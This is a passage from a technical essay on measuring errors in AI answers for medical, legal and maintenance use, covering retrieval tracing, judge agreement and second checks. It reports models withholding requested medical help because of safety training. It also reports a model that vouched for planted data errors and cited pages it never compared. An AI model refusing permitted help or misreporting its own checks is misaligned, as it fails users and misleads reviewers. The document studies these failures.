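*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores omission and commission on separate scales. It uses 60 medical scenarios in which good advice is likely to conflict with a model's safety training. For each one, Gringras, a physician, wrote a reference answer and a list of six to eight critical actions. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main run, but much of the detailed scoring came from a pilot that the registered plan had excluded.

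Harm from commission ranged from 0 to 3, and harm from omission from 0 to 4. Of the six models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average for commission, 0.09, but the second-highest for omission, 1.13, partly because 18 of its 125 scored answers were empty. An empty answer contains no errors of commission, so measuring commission alone would have counted these answers in the model's favour. Excluding the empty answers, its omission average was 0.64.

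Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers by working through the list of critical actions, while Gemini 3 Flash used a shorter rubric. Claude found some harm from omission in 551 of the answers that both models scored, and Gemini gave 477 of those 551 (87 percent) a zero.

Two physicians used Gemini's rubric on 100 answers, and each agreed with Gemini about as closely as with the other physician, or more closely. The problem lay in the rubric, which limited the omission score to 1 if the answer offered at least one concrete step that the user could take. Advice to send the patient to an emergency department often met that condition. A rubric for the valve based on whether the technician could replace the seal with the answer's help would be too lenient on answer A in the same way. High agreement between a judge and experts offers little reassurance if both use a rubric like that.

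The checklist scores have problems too. Claude was also one of the six models under test, physicians had scored only seven of the same answers, and one person wrote all the references. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't get a new prescription for six weeks, and asks for a tapering schedule. Claude refused to give one and suggested several ways to get a short-term prescription, and its answer received an omission score of 2. But the reference says that ten days is too short for a safe taper, and no guideline supports its schedule. Some doctors would surely prefer the referral. The 477 zeros show how much two scoring rules can differ on the same text, but they don't measure how many of those patients would have been harmed.

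The wording of a question also changed what the models left out. Claude did provide a taper schedule when the same case came from a psychiatrist. Across five models, answers to doctors contained 82 percent of the critical actions that conflict with safety training, while answers to patients contained 69 percent. For other critical actions, the figures were 73 percent for doctors and 71 percent for patients. A plant should write its test questions in the words its technicians use, because an engineer's phrasing might get a more complete answer.

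### Are severity ratings too subjective?

A count of critical errors may depend more on raters' opinions than a measure of accuracy does, so it matters how closely the raters agree. In NOHARM, three physicians' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5 percent of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. Under this rule, physicians count as agreeing even if one gives a 7, meaning that omitting the action would cause mild harm, and another gives a 9, meaning severe harm. The figure therefore shows that the physicians agreed on what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful it would be not to do it.

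Wu and colleagues call severe ratings "inherently noisy", so they required all three physicians to agree. This prevents one overcautious physician from having an error counted as severe, but it also excludes some errors that are severe. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe error 80 percent of the time, all three would do so only about half the time. If one critical error is enough to fail an answer, split ratings should go to an adjudicator instead. Clegg and colleagues similarly suggest human review when automatic evaluators disagree on a critical judgment.

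Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. In Wang's study, three people scored 519 answers for severity. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three. For the LLM judges, it was 0.37 for one judge and 0.55 for the average of two.

Those judges also tended to score answers too high. A manual check of 340 answers that they had scored 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a 100-answer pilot, the judges flagged every answer that the human rater had scored 2.5 or higher, but the reported rates imply only two such answers and nine false alarms.

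In translation, by contrast, graders tend to underrate the severity of errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that trained experts found 65 percent of the major errors in a set of translations, but rated about one in six of the errors they found far too low. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more of the errors and underrated a similar share. Finding errors and grading their severity are partly separate skills, so even a judge that finds errors well needs its severity ratings checked.

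Agreement depends heavily on what the raters have to decide. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three LLM judges rated the risks in 1,200 medical answers. Krippendorff's alpha for severity was 0.71 for statements about dosage, where the wording makes the problem explicit, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims, which take clinical judgment to assess. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found a similar difficulty in judging whether replies in counselling dialogues were harmful. A model's verdicts matched people's 78 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa was at most 0.39.

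Models may also rank errors differently from people. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students and four models to score image descriptions that each contained one error. The students scored descriptions with a wrong clothing colour 16 points out of 100 lower than those with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the types of error much as the students did. The students' ranking also differed from that of participants in an earlier experiment, who judged colour errors to be worse than gender errors. Image descriptions differ greatly from maintenance manuals, but a team can't assume that a model used as a judge will rank errors as its engineers would unless it is given their priorities.

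This is a good reason to write narrow criteria, such as "could expose a person to line pressure", which is easier to apply consistently than "serious". It is a weaker reason to go back to plain accuracy, because that also rests on a judgment about severity, that all errors matter equally. If the experts can't agree whether an error is critical, as may happen with the torque error, the team can report the number of failed answers twice, once counting that error as critical and once not.

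## Did the error come from the search, the documents or the model?

The team can't work out what to repair from a count of failed answers alone. Answer C names the wrong seal, which could have happened in at least three ways. Someone may have forgotten to load revision 5, or the search may have returned revision 4 instead. The model may also have received both revisions and used the old one, which is the only one of these three problems that a better model would help with.

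### Tracing answer C

To find the cause of an error, the team needs a log of the passages the search returned. Suppose the log lists five passages, all from revision 4, and the model cited all of them. Most of the measures below come from Kim and colleagues, who count a passage as relevant if it supports at least one required claim.

| Question | Measure | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information in the collection? | Required claims found in revision 5 ÷ all required claims | 9/9 |
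| Are the retrieved passages current? | Passages from revision 5 ÷ all retrieved passages | 0/5 |
| Did the search find relevant passages? | Passage precision: relevant passages ÷ all retrieved passages | 5/5 |
| Did the search find everything needed? | Coverage: required claims that the passages support ÷ all required claims | 8/9 |
| Did the model pick the right passages? | Selection precision: relevant passages cited ÷ all retrieved passages cited | 5/5 |
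| Did the model miss any? | Selection recall: relevant passages cited ÷ relevant passages retrieved | 5/5 |
| Is the answer correct? | Claim precision | 9/10 |

The answer does not cover the claim about the fluorocarbon seal. Revision 5 is in the collection, so the error came from the search, which failed to return it. The model accurately repeated what it received.

Passage precision is perfect because every revision 4 passage still supports some step that didn't change. A tester who checked only relevance would conclude that the search works well, so the team has to check separately which revision each passage comes from.

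The team can confirm the diagnosis by replacing the old page on seals with the one from revision 5 and asking the question again. If the answer changes to fluorocarbon, restricting the search to current revisions should fix the problem. If the answer is still nitrile, the model is also at fault.

Answer A also has a coverage of 8/9, but the missing claim is the one about the lockout. Answer B has full coverage, and its error appears only at the end, where the model wrote 58 instead of 85.

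### Sixteen types of error

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sort errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. They ran a typical industrial RAG system on 3,108 English questions about subjects such as finance, law and medicine. An LLM judge marked 832 answers wrong, and the researchers' software assigned each one to a stage:

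| Stage | Types of error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large; text cut off from its context | 239 |
| Retrieval | Relevant chunk missed; chunks only loosely related; keywords match but the meaning doesn't | 262 |
| Reranking | Needed chunk dropped; irrelevant chunk promoted | 59 |
| Generation | Answering when the documents don't; fabrication; relying on training data; incomplete answer; misreading; answering a different question; wrong order of events; wrong number | 272 |

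One of the chunking errors involved a question about why the Philippines gets so many typhoons. The chunk with the answer had "the country" in place of "the Philippines," so the search ranked it too low. Misreading accounted for 178 of the 832 wrong answers, while fabrication, the error people most associate with language models, accounted for only 34.

The software works backwards, attributing the error to generation if the model received enough of the needed chunks. Otherwise, it checks whether the reranker dropped them, then whether the chunks contain the question's key concepts, and attributes the error to retrieval if neither check finds a fault. It chose the same stage as human annotators for 57.8 percent of 377 errors, which gives a kappa of about 0.41. This agreement is too low to rely on the software's diagnosis of a single answer.

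"Enough" is also a risky standard for safety, so critical claims need to be traced one by one. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool that makes similar checks, sets its retrieval threshold at 70 percent because systems can often answer correctly from partial evidence. Answer A, with coverage of 8/9, would clear that threshold, and the lockout error would be attributed to the model even though the model never received the text about the lockout.

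Teams can still use the overall counts to decide what to fix. When Leung and colleagues split text at sentences and passed more chunks to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, although generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. But both changes are standard, so a team might have made them without diagnosing the errors.

The classification leaves out faults in the documents themselves. Answer C would probably count as a missed retrieval. The obvious fix, retrieving more chunks, could give the model both revisions with no indication of which one is in force.

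Errors in agentic systems are harder to trace because these systems search several times before answering. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known search step and let the system continue. A coverage-based method located 91 percent of the faults planted at the first step and none of those at the second or third, because it almost always identified the first step as the source. An LLM judge and a method that tries repairing individual steps located only 25 to 48 percent of the later faults.

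### The 18-expert medical study

Kim and colleagues measured every stage on 200 medical questions, half from patients and half modelled on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The search covered PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of articles for clinicians. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations, and pairs of them labelled a sample of each kind to measure agreement:

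| Question for the expert | Annotations | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage support this required statement? | 30,800 | 0.76 |
| Does this reference come from this passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Is this statement in the answer true? | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Does the answer contain this required statement? | 7,700 | 0.74 |

The search performed badly. It returned 16 passages per question, but only 22 percent of them were relevant, and for 31 percent of questions none were. The passages covered 33 percent of the required statements.

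The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages. Only 41 percent of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it used 49 percent of the relevant ones available. For Llama, the figures were 43 and 28 percent. Of all Llama's references, 38 percent did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77 percent of those.

Without retrieval, 68 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 39.5 percent of Llama's were free of factual errors. With retrieval, these shares fell by 6 points and 1 point, respectively. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than 2 points for both models. The share of required statements that the answers included fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 0.4 points for GPT-4o.

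Much of the harm came from irrelevant passages. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, because a passage written for a different context gave 25 as the upper limit. Like answer C, the second answer was grounded in a passage but wrong. When no retrieved passage supported a required statement, Llama included the statement 45 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when answering from memory. Retrieval helped when the model found and cited a supporting passage, which raised Llama's rate of including required statements from 51 to 57 percent.

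The findings about the search are better supported than the finding that factuality fell. The six-point fall represents only 12 of 200 answers, and an alpha of 0.51 means that experts often disagreed about what was true. Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems remain reliable because one expert judged all four answers to a question. Using the same expert cancels out differences in strictness between experts, but not inconsistency within one expert's judgments.

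The researchers also tried two fixes: a filter for irrelevant passages, trained on the experts' labels, and a search that used the model's own first answer as the query. With both, Llama beat its score without retrieval by 12 points on one medical benchmark and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages. GPT-4o gained nothing on three other benchmarks, where it already scored above 86 percent.

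### What newer models do with retrieved passages

Both of those models date from 2024. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues report in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points across ten medical datasets. They attribute the small effect to the models' poor use of evidence. But their five models date from the same period as Kim and colleagues' models or earlier, and their main measure for open questions was ROUGE-L, a score that barely changes when an answer gives the wrong dose or torque.

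*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The system's collection held a relevant chunk for 96.5 percent of queries, yet retrieval lowered answer scores by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. *MAM-AI* suggests that the larger model could already answer the queries without retrieval, so the passages were mostly a distraction.

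Retrieval looks much more useful on unfamiliar material. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on questions about rare clinical cases. Leading models did poorly from memory, but GPT-5.2 and o4-mini scored about 82 percent with retrieved case reports. The clinical RAG tools in NOHARM also had the lowest rates of severe errors.

These results are compatible if retrieval helps mainly when the documents contain information the model can't supply from memory. No model can supply the torque for a private plant's valve from memory, so the medical findings don't justify letting technicians use a model without the manual. The findings do make it more important to measure coverage. A strong model can often fill a gap in the medical passages from memory, but if the torque is missing, any value it gives will be a guess.

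### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in spring 2024, when LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". They registered 202 questions in advance, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, overturned cases and questions with false premises.

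They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. A narrower definition that covers only invented sources would find no hallucinations in a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, a real case, for every claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
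|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of them. A separate grader regraded 48 of the answers, and the two sets of grades agreed with a kappa of 0.77.

The tools failed at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20 percent of Westlaw's, so better search would have prevented a smaller share of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Between 23 and 38 percent of each tool's hallucinated answers involved a source that did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court had overruled it. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool retrieved, but not which parts the model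 received, so they had to infer some of these causes.

One such answer is much like answer C. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. The link leads to a real case on the right subject. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the text in place, which would leave readers no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

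Confirming that the cited case exists would not catch the *Arturo D.* error, and even TREC's support checks can accept an outdated passage. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the source supports the claim under the relevant jurisdiction and date. For the valve, this means checking that the source covers the right valve model and revision.

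### The vendors' replies and later tests

The study's first version covered only one product from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, because the company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. In a statement carried by infoDOCKET, the company objected that the researchers had used that one product, Ask Practical Law AI, for a purpose it wasn't designed for. It then gave them access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

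Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests of AI-Assisted Research showed about 90 percent accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis also said its data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, LexisNexis said it promised genuine linked citations, not perfect answers.

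The objection about question types is fair. Magesh and colleagues made their questions deliberately hard and say their rates aren't estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. But the vendors' replies included no questions or grades that outsiders could check.

Later tests have not settled the question. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, law firms wrote 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Three legal tools scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80. Vals AI graded the quality of sources separately, and there the legal tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT. Vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published, so the published scores may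 overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ tools, which survey the law of all 50 states, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions it should have. The researchers had to cut the background information to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions, which may have lowered its score.

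The research system STARA scored 83 percent. Afane and colleagues examined its apparent errors and found that many were omissions by the government lawyers who compiled the reference. Correcting for these omissions raised its score to 92 percent. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and the team did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the gap between STARA's corrected score and theirs is unreliable. But the omissions are a good reason to recheck the reference before attributing errors to the search or the model.

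Unverified citations also continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker listing 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, though the tracker covers many kinds of AI tool.

### Forcing the model to quote exactly

In aircraft maintenance, even an accurate paraphrase may not comply with the approved procedure. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that makes it impossible for a model to misquote inside marked quotations. The project involved Airbus Protect and the University of Toulouse.

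A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores into probabilities. In this system, the model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The software then allows only tokens that continue an exact, unbroken quotation from a retrieved passage, or a closing bracket that ends the quotation. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.

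Between 98 and 100 percent of the resulting quotations appeared word for word in the passages, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers only asked the models to put quotations in brackets, the share ranged from 37 to 96 percent. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the restriction never switched on.

An exact quotation can still be the wrong one because, as Signé and colleagues acknowledge, the model still decides which text to quote. On 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space, every quotation by the model Qwen3-4B was genuine, but the quoted text matched the reference exactly only 40 percent of the time. This measure is strict, since one extra word counts as a failure. When the quoted text only had to contain the right words, the score was 88.5 percent. The questions came from a general reading-comprehension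 dataset, not from maintenance manuals, and the model always received the right passage, sometimes along with four irrelevant ones. The test therefore shows little about how the method would handle a failed search or an outdated revision.

In the valve example, the method would prevent the error in answer B if the model quoted the whole torque instruction, because no retrieved passage tells the technician to tighten those bolts to 58 N·m. It would not prevent the error in answer C, because the model could accurately quote revision 4's instruction to fit a nitrile seal.

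A quotation can also start or stop in the wrong place. If the manual contains "Do not open the drain port until the line is isolated", the software would accept "open the drain port" as an exact quotation. Showing the full sentence and the manual's revision number beside each quotation would help a technician notice a missing "not" or an old manual. It would not help with answer A, where the problem is an instruction the model never quoted.

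## What does a second, independent check add?

A team can trace an error to its cause only after someone notices it. Cross-verification, which means checking the answer again by a second method, can catch errors the first reviewer missed. It helps to the extent that the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

### Four ways to check an answer again

A person or a model checks an answer against its source by looking up each claim in the governing document (revision 5 for the valve) and marking the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.

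The team asks the system the same question several times in fresh sessions and treats any claim that changes between runs as suspect.

A second model can also review the answer and list the errors it finds. It receives the answer and the manual, but not the first reviewer's verdict or the conversation that produced the answer.

A second expert can do the same job by hand, and also shouldn't see the first verdict, because of the risk of anchoring.

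These checks would probably do as follows on the three faulty valve answers:

| Check | A: no lockout | B: 58 N·m | C: old seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against retrieved passages | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Claims against revision 5 | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Repeated run | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Second model with revision 5 | May find it | Finds it | Finds it |
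| Second expert with revision 5 | May find it | Finds it | Finds it |

Swapping two digits is a random slip, so it is unlikely to happen in every run. But the same question usually retrieves the same passages, so answers A and C would be much the same each time. Checking the answer's claims can't reveal that the lockout is missing.

### What two checkers miss together

The arithmetic for a person and an AI looking for hazards applies to any two checkers. If each misses 10 percent of a system's errors, the share missed by both is 1 percent when their misses are unrelated and 10 percent when they miss the same errors.

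Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

Share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. That rises to 5 percent if the second checker misses half of what the first missed. Testing the checkers separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 10 percent on its own.

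A second checker also raises more false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers, independently of the other, a team that acts on any objection will reject 9.75 percent of them. A team that acts only when both object will reject just 0.25 percent of correct answers, but it will catch only 81 percent of wrong ones, fewer than one checker would catch alone. Acting on any objection is usually the better rule for critical errors, provided someone has time to read the extra alarms.

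### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, most of them through multiple-choice answers recorded on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Stanford's Helm leaderboard (71 models), they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models), the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. A team that relied on disagreement between two models to flag errors would have had no warning on about 60 percent of the Helm questions that both models failed.

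Using models from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Shared errors also distorted grading when the researchers used one model's answers as the key. Models less accurate than that one scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

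Repeated runs measure how consistently a model answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, which had answered hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the science results, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong.

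Newer models did better in a small follow-up with ten runs per question. When their answers agreed that strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 percent. The questions were very difficult and the models had no documents, so a system reading the right manual should make far fewer errors. Still, consistency is only weakly linked to correctness, so getting the same answer ten times is not enough reason to accept it.

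Agreement between models can mislead on matters of judgment too. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnosed why a pupil had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human reference at only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three scored 0.568 against that reference, lower than the best single model.

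The models all tended to blame a misunderstood concept. In one excerpt, the transcript cut off before the pupil finished, but all three still diagnosed a conceptual gap. The human reference has 21 of the 100 excerpts labelled as impossible to diagnose, while each model gave that label to only 9 or 10.

The human reference is also open to question, because the two raters' kappa was only 0.588 before they discussed their disagreements. The study is therefore weak evidence that the people were right and the models wrong, but better evidence that three models can share a bias that a vote among them won't remove.

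Even a different kind of checker can repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to an inexpensive LLM judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

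### When a second model helps

Shared errors reduce the value of a second model, but they don't eliminate it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent.

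The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, did not help. It found 20 percent of the errors per review, while Claude found 27 percent when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session.

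The size of the gain is also uncertain. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by shared Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews found. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

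GPT-5.4 added little on omissions. It found 21 percent of the missing functions, compared with 19 percent for Claude, and 58 percent of the factual errors, compared with 48 percent for Claude. Plant staff who want a second model to notice when an answer omits a lockout should give it a list of the claims the answer must contain, or at least ask it directly what is missing.

Whether a person would do better than an automatic reviewer depends on the task. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of automatic reviewers for research papers, the most thorough system found 64 percent of the critical flaws, while the human reviewers found 31 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined software agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. There, an LLM judge caught about a fifth of the problems that human reviewers confirmed, and none of the 23 in one batch. Some of those problems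 were visible only across the whole conversation.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

A team with two checkers can use capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology, to try to estimate how many errors both missed. A biologist catches, marks, and releases some animals, then later catches a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the population is probably not much larger than the number caught.

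Researchers brought the method to software inspection in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two inspectors read the same document separately, and an error that both report counts as a recapture. If the first inspector finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m errors are on both lists, then

Estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose two engineers separately check a few hundred answers from the valve system. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 12 that the first also found. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 errors. The second engineer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60 percent. If the second engineer finds 60 percent of all errors, then 15 is 60 percent of the total. That makes the total 25, so both engineers missed about two errors.

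With small numbers, a correction by Chapman reduces the formula's bias:

Estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

This gives 24.8 for the valve. By the usual variance formula, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 28. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through the formula on another problem.

The calculation assumes that the engineers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, some errors are easier to find than others, and both engineers tend to find the easy ones. This makes m too large and the estimate too low.

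The true total is known for Song's planted errors, so they show how far off the formula's estimate can be. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35 = 102 errors, but there were 150. Together the models found 85 different errors, so a team using the formula would have expected about 17 more, when 65 remained. Chapman's version also gives 102, and its confidence interval, which ends at about 115, still falls short of 150 because it accounts for chance but not for the models' tendency to miss the same errors.

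In the worst case, both engineers read only the manual's page on seals. Neither notices a missing lockout, their lists match exactly, and the formula gives zero remaining errors.

Human inspectors produce the same bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) estimated defect counts from NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20 percent and no extreme outliers.

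El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reported more favourable results. In their simulations, using Chapman's estimate to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again. The two findings are compatible because an underestimate can still be high enough to show that a document needs more work. A safety team can therefore treat an estimate of many remaining errors as a good reason to keep checking, without taking an estimate of zero as a good reason to stop.

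### Planting errors to test the checker

Planted errors can help calibrate a judge. They also avoid much of this guesswork, because the team knows how many there are. For the valve system, the team could take 40 answers that experts have confirmed as correct and plant one error, such as a deleted lockout, in each of 20. The checker then reviews all 40, and the team counts the planted errors it finds and the false alarms on the unchanged answers.

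Planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in use. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, a claim stronger than the evidence supported, or a reversed conclusion.

The checker shouldn't be told how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt included that number, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

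A person or model also has to decide whether a checker's comment describes the planted error, and can be too generous. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tests for this by adding six sham defects per document to the list its judges match comments against. These defects were never planted, so any match to one is a judge's mistake.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows why a second, independent check is worthwhile. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data that a person had extracted from ten documents about health and planning. The model described the data as accurate and suggested small improvements. The researchers then changed publication dates, swapped rows and columns, inserted random sentences, and asked again. The model found 2 of the 39 errors. It confirmed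 many of the wrong entries as correct, sometimes citing the page they supposedly came from.

The model's first verdict happened to be right, since a second person had also found no significant errors in the data. But the planted errors showed that the model would have approved most of the data even if it had been wrong, so its verdict was weak evidence. A current model checking one claim at a time would very likely do better, because current models are much stronger and each prompt in the study covered five documents and many items. A team still needs to measure how well its own checker works, because a model can produce an equally confident report, with page numbers, without comparing anything.

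Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If a checker finds 18 of 20 planted errors, or 90 percent, and 9 real errors, there were probably about 10 real errors in total, so about one remains. This is capture-recapture again, with the planted errors as the marked animals. Here too, the estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

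### A worked protocol: the cardiology-guideline study

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, combined several of these checks on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines:

1. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. It marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
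3. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the checker examined the new answer, for up to three rounds.
4. The researchers ran the whole process three times with each of four search settings, which produced 1,920 final answers.
5. They audited all 606 claims that the checker had refuted in the first round. A physician confirmed the ones that they classed as real errors.
6. GPT-5.4 judged those 606 claims again, along with 300 that the checker had supported, for a total of 906 judgments.
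7. The same physician judged 100 of the 300 supported claims without seeing any model's verdict.

Only 284 of the 606 refuted claims, or 47 percent, were real errors. The checker was wrong about 235 others, which agreed with the guideline. Another 50 were correct according to other sources. The last 37 followed a different version of the guideline. The researchers counted these separately, but a plant would have to treat them as errors, as in answer C.

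Repeating the run flagged many more errors. The audit confirmed 59 distinct errors. A single run flagged between 36 and 41 percent of them, depending on the search setting, and three runs together flagged between 71 and 80 percent. However, each run began with a newly written answer, so a run may have failed to flag some errors simply because its answer didn't contain them. The 59 also include only errors that at least one run had flagged.

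The second judge agreed with the first checker only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505. It upheld 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 false alarms. If the team had acted only on claims that both models refuted, the share of real errors among the claims it acted on would have risen from 47 to 61 percent, but it would have missed 50 real errors.

The second judge was more useful for deciding what the physician should read. Of the 300 claims that the first checker had supported, the second judge disputed 11, and the physician found 3 of those 11 to be wrong (27.3 percent). Of 89 claims chosen at random from the other 289, only 2 were wrong (2.2 percent). Because the physician read every disputed claim but only some of the others, the overall error rate has to weight the two groups by their size:

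(289 ÷ 300) × 2.2% + (11 ÷ 300) × 27.3% ≈ 3.2%

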